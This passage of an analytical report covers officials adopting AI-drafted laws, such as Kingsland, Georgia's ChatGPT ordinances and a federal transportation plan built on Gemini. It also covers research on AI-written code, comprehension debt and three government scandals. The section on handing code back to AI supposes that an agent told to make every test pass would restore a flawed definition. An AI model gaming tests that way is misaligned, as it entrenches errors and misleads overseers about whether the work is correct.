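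Some legislators openly use AI to work on bills. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, says in McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that she uses language models for research, brainstorming and revising bill text, and then runs the result by another person. In January 2026 a group of conservative House Republicans announced a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with an AI tool called the Byrd Bot, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool generates bill text meant to comply with the Byrd Rule, which limits what Congress can put in certain budget bills. The plan's sponsors have good reason to want text that complies, but compliance doesn't show that a policy will do what they hope.

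McQue found no regulations that limit the use of AI to write laws or require a person to draft them. Staff in Congress are often unsure what their institution allows. Wilson (2026), who trains them to use AI, told a House subcommittee in March that staff feel behind and overwhelmed, and that the House's AI center had operated without dedicated staff or funding.

### Kingsland, Georgia

The fullest record of AI drafting comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. Steven Hsieh, reporting for Transformer, sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions in which officials had worked on laws. Some refused, many were still searching when the story appeared in November 2026, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager, handed over the entire history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November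 2023 to September 2026. An official who hands over everything may not be typical, so other cities may review AI drafts more or less carefully than Kingsland did.

Spell first used ChatGPT mainly for office tasks such as revising emails. By the spring of 2025 he was using it several times on almost every weekday, and for more important work. This included rules on zoning exceptions, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers, according to Guillaud (2026) in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?*. One prompt produced an anti-discrimination policy that the city passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

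Spell began the data center ordinance on December 23, 2025, by giving ChatGPT a set of rules proposed in another Georgia county and asking for a Kingsland version. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the final document, including the noise and water standards. The council passed the ordinance 3-0 in March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work and admitted they didn't know who had put it together.

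The ordinance required large data centers to stay 500 feet from residential zones in most cases and to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). It allowed the centers only in light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial district, as Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) notes. It also let the city manager waive the cooling requirement. The city had held no public hearing, although Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions. Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

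Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. A local news outlet reported the request. Spell learned about the missing hearing at a meeting with an environmental group, and the commander of a nearby submarine base urged the city to hold off. In early May, eight weeks after the vote, the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, and Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The businessman withdrew the request. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

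In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for rules on backflow, which occurs when used water runs back into the supply pipes. ChatGPT ended its reply by offering to turn the draft into a full ordinance. Spell typed "yes" 40 seconds later, and also accepted its offers of a fee resolution and a guide for staff and customers. The session lasted about three minutes, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. When Hsieh asked the city's water superintendent about the fees, the superintendent didn't recognize one of them and said that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge.

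The data center ordinance attracted scrutiny because 700 acres of forest were at stake. With the fee mistake, a customer would pay $250 instead of $25 over ten years. Hardly anyone would go to court over that, and the mistake came to light because a reporter happened to ask the right person.

Spell told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city uses a draft as written if it needs no changes. The chat lasted three minutes, though Spell could have studied the text for hours afterward. But the superintendent knew that the annual fee was wrong, so either nobody asked the superintendent before the vote or the superintendent missed it. When Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that you would have to ask GPT where they came from.

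The backflow package also shows how AI can increase the amount of law a city adopts. From April 2025, more than half of ChatGPT's replies to Spell ended by suggesting a concrete next step. Spell didn't always accept, but each time he did, Kingsland could gain another document that nobody had planned to write. Someone in the city would then have to apply it and notice any errors in it.

### Twenty minutes for a federal rule

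The US Department of Transportation has considered doing this on a much larger scale. ProPublica obtained records and interviewed six staff members about a plan to draft federal transportation rules with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. The presenter gave Gemini a topic, and it produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the actual regulatory text.

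The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January 2026 that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Such rules can take months or years. "We want good enough," Zerzan said, according to meeting notes. By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not published it.

It is unclear how far the plan will spread. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no such effort, and one dismissed the claim as marketing. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, but with a lot of skepticism.

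The department would be relying on a smaller staff to catch Gemini's mistakes. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. Suppose a team used to spend 200 hours drafting a rule and 50 hours checking it, and Gemini cuts the drafting time to almost nothing. The team could produce about five times as many rules with the same 50 hours of checking for each. If it spent 150 hours checking each rule, it could still produce about two-thirds more than before. AI drafting therefore doesn't have to weaken review, but it will if managers use all the saved time to write more rules.

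### The lawyers who repair drafts

The House Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into bills, and its lawyers specialize in checking drafts. They now receive many drafts that staff or outside groups have written with ChatGPT or Claude. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to an anonymous person who had advised the office on AI, its lawyers spend more time fixing such drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves. This was one person's impression, and nobody has published measurements.

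The office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, almost three times as many bills as members introduced. That would be between six and seven documents a week for each of the 78 attorneys it has now. Its head, Warren Burke, said in 2025 that requests were up 72 percent from two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *It's absolutely terrifying*. AI may account for part of this growth, but the number of amendments was already rising before ChatGPT existed. The office has hired many lawyers to keep up, so average experience has fallen by 22 percent since 2019–2020, and 58 percent of its attorneys have served for less than ten years.

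TaxProf Blog's *AI slop floods legislative counsel after decades of declining congressional capacity* (2026) quotes an example of what AI tends to miss from Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024. A bill might need to provide money through a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and these can have very different effects. A $1,000 deduction reduces taxable income, so it saves $120 for a family that pays 12 percent on its last dollar of income and $370 for one that pays 37 percent. A $1,000 credit saves both families $1,000, as long as they owe that much tax. If a sponsor wanted to help poorer families but the draft used a deduction, the bill would give the most to the richest families, and the text would contain no visible mistake.

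The blog points out that congressional staff confused these terms long before they had AI. But AI may change the conversation between the lawyer and the bill's sponsor. A lawyer who drafts a bill from scratch has to ask the sponsor which families it should help, while one who receives twenty polished pages may assume that the sponsor has already decided.

### Errors and possible flawed objectives

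Most of the documented faults are plain errors or gaps, which people can correct without rethinking what the law is for.

| Fault | Kind of fault |
|---|---|
| A member of Congress left Claude's advice in language submitted for a defense bill | Plain error |
| Kingsland's ordinance named a zoning district that the city doesn't have | Plain error |
| Kingsland charged every year for something that should have cost $25 once | Plain error, but invisible to anyone who doesn't know how the fee should work |
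| Kingsland's draft rules for tiny houses required a distance of about 150 meters without specifying where to measure it from | Gap |
| Kingsland's city manager could waive the cooling requirement | Possibly a flawed objective, if the council would have objected to its effects |
| A bill meant for poorer families offers a deduction instead of a credit | Would be a flawed objective; Ballou describes the confusion in general, not a particular law |

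*City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the first case, in which Representative Anna Paulina Luna accidentally put the chatbot's advice into the public record. Mistakes like this are embarrassing but easy to find. A county planner from elsewhere spotted the fault in the tiny-house rules when Hsieh showed her the text. Otherwise, the first dispute between neighbors would probably have revealed it.

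Of the real cases, the waiver is the closest to a flawed objective. The council may have wanted to protect the city's water, and a manager who approved every waiver request could have defeated that purpose. But ordinances often allow waivers, and some council members might have been happy to leave the decision to Spell. The council rescinded the ordinance before any effect of the waiver could test their view.

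So far, there is no documented case of people coming to depend on an AI-drafted law with a flawed objective and keeping it in force after discovering the problem. The evidence only partly supports the first three steps of the argument: officials adopt AI-written text, the text contains faults, and reviewers miss some of them. In the one case where the stakes were high and the faults became public, the city withdrew the law.

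The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such laws don't exist, because they would be hard to find. Suppose that governments have adopted 100 AI-drafted provisions with flawed objectives, spread evenly over the past three years. If each flaw has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, about 14 would have come to light by now. If officials had disclosed the use of AI in only one case out of ten, the public would know of one or two on average, and the chance that it would know of none would be about 24 percent. With 1,000 such provisions, that chance would be less than one in a million. These rates are guesses, but they suggest that if AI-drafted law contained thousands of flawed objectives, the public would probably know of at least one, while dozens could exist without a publicly known case.

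### The case for letting AI draft

Officials would not necessarily write better laws without AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might be an improvement on some of them. Senior staff vet the interns' drafts and can vet AI's too. Kingsland is too small to have a lawyer on staff for every task, so without ChatGPT, Spell might have copied the other county's rules by hand, possibly including a district that Kingsland doesn't have. Or he might have written no rules, and the city would have had no standards for data centers when the businessman made his request.

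Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025) that AI could help legislators write more specific laws and so take back some power from the executive branch. Legislators often pass vague statutes and leave the details to government agencies, partly because they lack the time and expertise to write the details themselves. Specific laws became more valuable in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Sanders and Schneier have also warned that lobbyists could use AI to find small changes in wording that would benefit their clients without attracting notice.

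More specific laws would make some flaws easier to find. Critics can test a statute's detailed definition of a settled household, but not a promise of "appropriate support". But detailed laws also contain more definitions, targets and thresholds, which is where flawed objectives tend to appear. Mistakes in a statute are also harder to correct than mistakes in a regulation, because an agency can start changing its own regulation without a vote in Congress. If AI drafting moved many details from regulations into statutes, it could therefore make flaws both more visible and more entrenched.

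Nobody has established whether AI drafts contain more flaws than human ones. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests asking trained people and language models to look for mistakes and inconsistencies in the same draft legislation and comparing how well they do. To test for flawed objectives, researchers would also need to show sponsors the likely effects of each draft and ask whether they wanted those effects.

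Calo raises a different concern, that models trained on existing laws will reproduce them. This could help where the existing wording has worked well for decades, but it also makes many governments more likely to end up with the same flaw.

### What courts can catch

A federal agency that can't explain a number in an AI-drafted rule may lose the rule in court, because agencies must examine the evidence and give a reasoned explanation for what they do. Courts enforced this duty long before AI. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department, which now plans to use Gemini. The department's safety agency had scrapped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. It had concluded that the seat belts might not work well, but it hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The court held that the decision was arbitrary. *AI's growing role in rulemaking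 raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI will make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

An agency usually sets out its reasons for a rule in the preamble, where it also answers public comments. The presenter at the Transportation Department's demonstration called most of what goes into preambles "word salad" that Gemini could write. The remark was careless, because judges rely on preambles to decide whether the agency thought the matter through. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice, and judges are generally reluctant to investigate how officials reached a decision. If the preamble reads well and matches the evidence in the record, a court may never learn that nobody at the agency had considered the issue.

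Calo worries that AI could also weaken public comment, when outsiders can object to a rule before it takes effect. Agencies have to consider the comments they receive, but if AI tools flooded them with submissions, they might start to ignore comments, including those from people the rule would harm.

People and companies can challenge a federal regulation in court long after it takes effect. They generally have six years to do so, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that this period starts when the rule first injures the person or company that sues. A business that opens in 2040 could therefore challenge a rule from 2026, unless a particular law sets a shorter limit. This helps only those who know that a rule is hurting them and can pay a lawyer.

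Courts are much less useful against a flawed objective in a statute. When a US law deals with benefits or business, federal judges normally ask only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for it. The exit rate in the benefits case would almost certainly pass, because counting how many people leave benefits is a rational way to judge a program meant to help them leave. South Africa's courts could go further with the automated grant vetting because its constitution guarantees access to social assistance. Even when a challenge to a regulation succeeds, the court often just sends the regulation back to the agency, which can adopt the same target again with a better explanation.

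No court ruled on the Kingsland ordinance. The legal requirement that mattered was the public hearing, which critics could demand without knowing that ChatGPT had written the ordinance or finding fault with its text. The backflow rules involved no zoning decision, so critics could not demand a hearing on them.

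## AI-written code and whether people can still change it

A critic could read Kingsland's data center ordinance in an evening, but the software behind a national benefits system can run to millions of lines, so ministers and the public rely on programmers to tell them what it does. Programmers now write much less of their code themselves. So far there is little sign that they find AI-written code harder to change, but they may know less about what it is for.

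### How much code AI writes

Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of more than 80 percent for May.

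At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two companies' figures are compatible because they measure different things. If an engineer tells an AI system what to build, rejects two drafts and accepts the third, AI has written all the code and a person has steered the change.

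Google and Microsoft each put AI's share of their new code at over 20 percent in 2025, according to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). Both companies develop AI, and AI developers probably use their own tools more than other companies do. There is no reliable estimate of AI's share of the code in public projects, but there are counts of its use. GitHub, the largest host of such projects, reported that more than 1.1 million public repositories (collections of a project's code and its history) used AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. One research dataset contains close to a million changes that AI agents proposed in under a year, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). Both counts can miss code that a programmer copied from a chatbot without saying so.

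### Whether AI-written code is harder to change

In the most direct test, programmers extended code that strangers had written with AI. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, recruited 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. Some first used AI assistants to add a feature to a web application, while others did so without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to 75 new participants, who extended them without AI.

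The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes when it had been written with AI assistance and 173 minutes when it hadn't. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and the true effect could range from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either. The trial found no evidence that AI made the code harder to change, but it can't rule out that AI made it moderately harder. Extending a small application for a few hours is also much easier than maintaining a large system for years.

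Liu and colleagues collected 302,600 commits (saved changes) that five AI assistants had made in 6,299 public repositories, and ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each one. The commits introduced 484,366 problems. Almost nine in ten were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually stop it from working. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed.

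Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code. The study had no comparable figure for human programmers, so it can't show that AI is worse. About 21 percent of the problems less than three months old remained, compared with 23 percent of those more than nine months old. If developers kept fixing old problems at a steady rate, a smaller share of the older ones should have remained. Perhaps developers fix most problems quickly or not at all, but the age groups are hard to compare because the assistants also changed over the period.

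Studies comparing AI-written code with human-written code disagree about which needs more bug fixes. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files written by AI agents and 508 written by people in the same 100 projects for at least six months. The agents' files received about half as many changes as the human files in the first month, and bug fixes made up 12 percent of changes to them, compared with 17 percent for the human files. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code. Agents' lines lasted about as long as people's, but within 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of them, compared with 2.7 percent of human lines.

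Other results are mixed. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reversed commits by the agent Claude Code 32 percent less often than human ones. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found reports of both improvements and new risks. GitClear has suggested that teams revise AI-assisted code more often, but it sells tools for measuring programmers' work, and its figure describes an overall trend during years when much else about programming changed.

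### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from how researchers measure code survival. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analyzed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Under almost every method, code from agents that worked under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code.

For Devin, an agent that works more autonomously, the result depended on whether the analysis treated each line of code as independent. When it did, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That number fell to 3 after accounting for the fact that a single commit often changes many lines in the same project. The studies of historical persistence had a similar problem because neighboring towns are not independent either.

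How researchers identify bug fixes can also change the result. Rules that search for keywords in programmers' notes agreed poorly with human judgments, whereas language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the finding about extra bug fixes depended on which method they used.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* found larger gaps between agents than between agents and people on several measures, so an average for "AI code" may not describe any one agent well. A fairer test would give agents and people the same problems. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan such a test in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* but have not published results. They plan to have agents redo repairs that developers made before 2021, using a pool of about 628,000 reported issues.

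Even a perfect measure of how often code changes would be hard to interpret. Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may leave agents' files alone because the code works, because they don't understand it or because nobody uses it. An unchanged file could therefore be a success or an early case of entrenchment. People made 83 percent of the later changes to the agents' files, which is more reassuring. Rahman and colleagues also found, with each method they used, that people made most of the changes to agent code. In these projects, at least, people could still change what AI had written.

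AI agents themselves may have more trouble changing AI-written code than human-written code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the working parts of functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept the rewrites that passed the same tests as the human originals, then asked agents to solve a further problem starting from either the rewrite or the original. They tested four models on four sets of tasks, and in 12 of the 16 combinations agents solved fewer problems when they started from agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points.

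Standard complexity measures mostly did not explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better. Two programs can therefore pass the same tests even though one is harder for an agent to build on, and reviewers could easily miss the difference.

### Comprehension debt

*Comprehension debt* is the gap between the code in use and what anyone understands of it. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied it in the diaries of 207 students. Some had accepted AI-written code without knowing why it worked, and got stuck when they needed to modify it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) notes that a team can delegate a lot to AI and still check and explain what it accepts,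 while one critical part that nobody understands can create a large debt.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses the related term *cognitive debt* for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. About eight weeks into a project, one of Storey's student teams found that even simple changes broke other parts of the program. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Teams had this problem long before AI, but a programmer who writes code by hand has to form at least a partial picture of how it works.

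A randomized trial by Anthropic suggests that AI assistance can weaken programmers' understanding of the code they write. In the trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers built two features with a programming library they didn't know, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz shortly afterward, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill people need to supervise AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

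Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent, while two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious.

The quiz tested how well people knew a library, not how well they understood a program they had just made. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested that understanding with 35 students, academics and developers. Each participant completed one short programming task by hand and another with an AI chatbot, then searched both programs for errors that the researchers had planted. On average, they found 11 percent more errors in the code they had written themselves and took 20 percent less time.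 Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

Results from other kinds of learning are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

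The amount of code may be a bigger problem than any loss of skill. According to Infobae, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who used to contribute 100 lines a day would now contribute 4,500, which would take more than eleven hours to check at a careful reading speed of 400 lines an hour. One practitioner told Lyu and colleagues that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them.

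### Handing the code back to AI

Some teams ask AI to maintain code they don't understand. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build AI coding agents and surveyed another 80. They found that some developers give bugs to an agent to diagnose and repair, then run regression tests to check that whatever worked before still works. Only 53.9 percent of survey responses rated this practice effective, the lowest share of the 12 practices surveyed. The researchers point out that it avoids the comprehension debt without reducing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI.

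This may be sensible for an ordinary bug, but a flawed objective may be built into the regression tests. In the benefits case, the tests would check that the software counts a household as settled after a year without benefits. If a programmer corrected the definition, those tests would fail. An agent told to make every test pass might then restore the old definition.

One interviewee suggested keeping the specification and tests, and having AI write a new program from them whenever the old one needs replacing. This would make the code almost disposable, so it could hardly become entrenched. But if the specification set the exit rate as the objective, every new version would optimize for it too.

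### Code that nobody can read and code whose purpose nobody can state

Storey separates cognitive debt from *intent debt*, which builds up when nobody has properly recorded a system's goals, constraints and reasons. The two problems affect flawed objectives differently.

Suppose one line of the benefits software marks a household as settled after twelve months. A beginner could see what the line does and change the number in a minute. But the people who chose twelve months have retired, and nobody knows whether they meant it as evidence of steady work, matched it to the budget year or copied it from another law. So officials can't tell whether the line achieves its purpose.

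Now suppose that the code is unreadable, but the original ministers left a note explaining that a settled household should have a steady income from work. A university team could find the flaw by checking incomes, as in the original scenario, without reading the code. European officials similarly investigated TikTok's feed without needing the exact algorithm.

| | Purpose on record | Purpose unknown |
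|---|---|---|
| Readable code | People can find the flaw and correct it easily | People could easily change the rule but don't know that it is wrong |
| Unreadable code | People can find the flaw from its results, but correcting it takes more work | People may neither notice the flaw nor know how to correct it |

Unreadable code makes a flaw harder to correct, but a flawed objective is hidden only when the code's purpose isn't recorded. Most of the maintainability studies therefore don't measure what would hide a flawed objective. An automatic checker can find an unused variable, but it would pass a tidy program optimized for the exit rate. Such a program might also need few bug fixes, since it would do what its specification required.

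The closest evidence on whether people know what AI-written code is for comes from an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues describe. In a group of 54 students, those who built a website with a coding agent scored substantially lower than those who used a chatbot on questions about what they remembered of their code and what its parts were for. The result suggests that people can lose track of what code is for even when they have just made it, though a student website is very different from a benefits system.

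AI can also leave better records than people do, because every instruction to an agent records what someone wanted in writing, if the organization keeps it. Kingsland's chat logs revealed far more about the origin of its ordinances than the public would normally learn. But the logs are only as informative as the instructions in them. The city manager's one-word "yes" to a backflow ordinance recorded the city's consent but no reason for any particular fee.

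### Whether better models make these findings out of date

AI has improved a great deal since researchers collected most of this evidence. Borg and colleagues ran their trial in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Sawada and colleagues studied files from December 2024 to July 2025. Patel and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Oertel and colleagues used a much smaller model with its reasoning mode turned off.

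Their error figures are therefore a poor guide to the code that leading models write in late 2026, and probably make it look worse than it is. The finding that people make 83 percent of later changes is also unlikely to hold at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes nearly all the code. If agents can now build on each other's work more reliably, the gap that Patel and colleagues measured may have shrunk or disappeared.

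The findings about people should last longer. A better model doesn't make people read code faster, and it gives them less reason to read it. A reviewer who finds a mistake in one change out of five will keep looking, but will probably stop if the rate falls to one in five hundred. Better code could therefore increase comprehension debt. But a strong model can also explain an unfamiliar program in minutes, so people who wanted to reduce the debt could do so with much less effort than before.

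People may not need to understand all AI-written code. A practitioner in Lyu and colleagues' study compared AI to compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into machine code for a processor. Programmers at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check their output, but most eventually stopped writing or reading machine code. The comparison is a good argument against requiring a person to read every line.

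But a compiler starts from a complete program, whereas an AI model often has to fill in what its instructions leave out. In the benefits case, the model would have to decide whether a household that gave up on the paperwork counts as settled. People could safely stop reading most of the code if they still made decisions like that one and wrote down their reasons. DeepMind's 88 percent figure doesn't measure how often its engineers make such decisions, because steering a change could mean choosing a definition or merely telling the agent to try again.

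## Whether formal authority is enough to correct a flaw

In the benefits case, parliament keeps the power to repeal the definition of a settled household but doesn't use it. Economists have a model of why people leave such powers unused. Three government scandals show how long this can last and what ends it.

### Approving what one can't check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for projects and proposes one to a superior. Each of them learns either what every project is worth or nothing. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. An uninformed superior approves the proposal, because their aims partly overlap and she might choose something worse on her own.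 The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

The superior's expected payoff is

u = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where E is the chance that she becomes informed, B is the value to her of the best project, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, α is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favorite project, and g(E) is what it costs her to investigate. She investigates up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it gained:

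(1 − αe) × B = g′(E)

Suppose a minister relies on an AI system that always has a draft law ready (e = 1). The best law is worth 100 to her and the system's draft is worth 80, so she gains 20 if she finds the best law herself. If investigating enough to find it with probability E lowers her payoff by kE²/2, she chooses E = 20/k.

| Cost factor k | Chance that the minister is informed | Chance that she approves the draft unchecked | Her payoff |
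|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 20% | 88 |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 84 |
| 100 | 20% | 80% | 82 |
| 400 | 5% | 95% | 80.5 |

As laws and code get harder to understand, the minister goes from making most decisions to making almost none. Her payoff falls by less than a tenth, so she has little reason to feel that anything has gone wrong.

Human subordinates work harder on proposals when a busy superior is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole therefore find that she can end up better or worse off when proposals are harder to investigate. She doesn't gain this extra effort from an AI system that writes a draft whenever someone asks for one.

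The table also assumes that the minister knows how good the drafts are on average. Suppose k is 25 and she believes that a draft is worth 95. She investigates only 20 percent of the time and expects a payoff of 95.5. If the drafts contain a flawed objective and are really worth 50, she gets 59.5. If she had known this, she would have investigated every draft and received 87.5. People will check an AI system less often when it has a better reputation, even if it no longer deserves that reputation.

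Information isn't always enough, either. Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who can stop a project after it has started, but only at a cost. She steps in only when the gain exceeds that cost, so she may knowingly leave a bad project running. The ministers from year eleven onward are in this position. Intervention is harder when several superiors have to agree, as the heads of nineteen separate systems might have to.

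### Three scandals and five requirements

To correct a flaw, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the rule or objective behind it, and have an alternative. The people in charge then have to agree to act, and someone has to pay for the change. None of the three scandals involved a language model, but in each, officials had the legal power from the beginning to stop the harm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took each person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for six months while correctly reporting no income. Averaging would assign A$500 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government wrongly claimed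 at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), and collected about A$751 million of it.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging would need new legislation. In March 2017 a tribunal member began ruling that such debts had no legal basis. The rulings stayed unpublished, and the government neither appealed them nor changed the scheme. It abandoned the method in November 2019, shortly before losing a test case in the Federal Court.

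The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Bugs sometimes produced shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office made the postmasters who ran its branches repay them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew about the problem before the launch, and that postmasters complained almost as soon as they had the system. The Post Office maintained that the data were accurate and used them to prosecute people until 2013. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. The inquiry also found that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*.

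Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 claimants won their main arguments in court in 2019. In 2024 the British and Scottish parliaments quashed convictions by statute, an unusual step. Scottish officials had identified 64 quashed convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* (2026).

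In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small mistakes. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of their own share of the childcare bill could owe the full €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to select claims for checking, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The repayment rule dated from 2005, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years. The court changed its position in October 2019, after pressure from parents, journalists, the national ombudsman and a few members of parliament. The government resigned in January 2021 and has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

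| Requirement | Robodebt (from 2015) | Horizon (from 1999) | Dutch childcare benefits (from 2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | By early 2017, through complaints | Almost at once, through complaints | By 2014, when parents began challenging decisions |
| Tracing it to its source | 2014, in legal advice | Before launch, by some Fujitsu staff | By March 2017, in a memo from a tax authority lawyer |
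| Having an alternative | Ask for payslips | Investigate a shortfall before blaming the postmaster | Recover only the amount overpaid |
| Agreeing to act | November 2019 | After the 2019 judgments | October 2019 |
| Paying for it | More than A$2.4 billion | More than £1.7 billion so far | Several billion euros |
| Time from start to correction | About 4 years | 20 years | 14 years |

All three governments had an alternative throughout, and in each case someone inside or close to the organization understood the fault at least two years before it ended. The longest delays came between that discovery and a decision to act. Robodebt's expected savings were already in the government's budget. Each conviction based on Horizon data gave the Post Office another reason not to question the data, since admitting a fault would have reopened all the earlier cases. The convictions made the fault harder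 to correct, much as dependent systems make it harder to change the definition of a settled household.

Aghion and Tirole's model also helps explain why knowledge stayed in the lower ranks. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ a lot from the superior's does better by withholding information that would make checking easier for the superior. In Australia, a later inquiry revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations into Robodebt, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Many of the inquiry's proposals were meant to get information to senior staff. For example, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff, and that senior officials hear about tribunal rulings that raise significant legal problems.

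### Why the scandals ended

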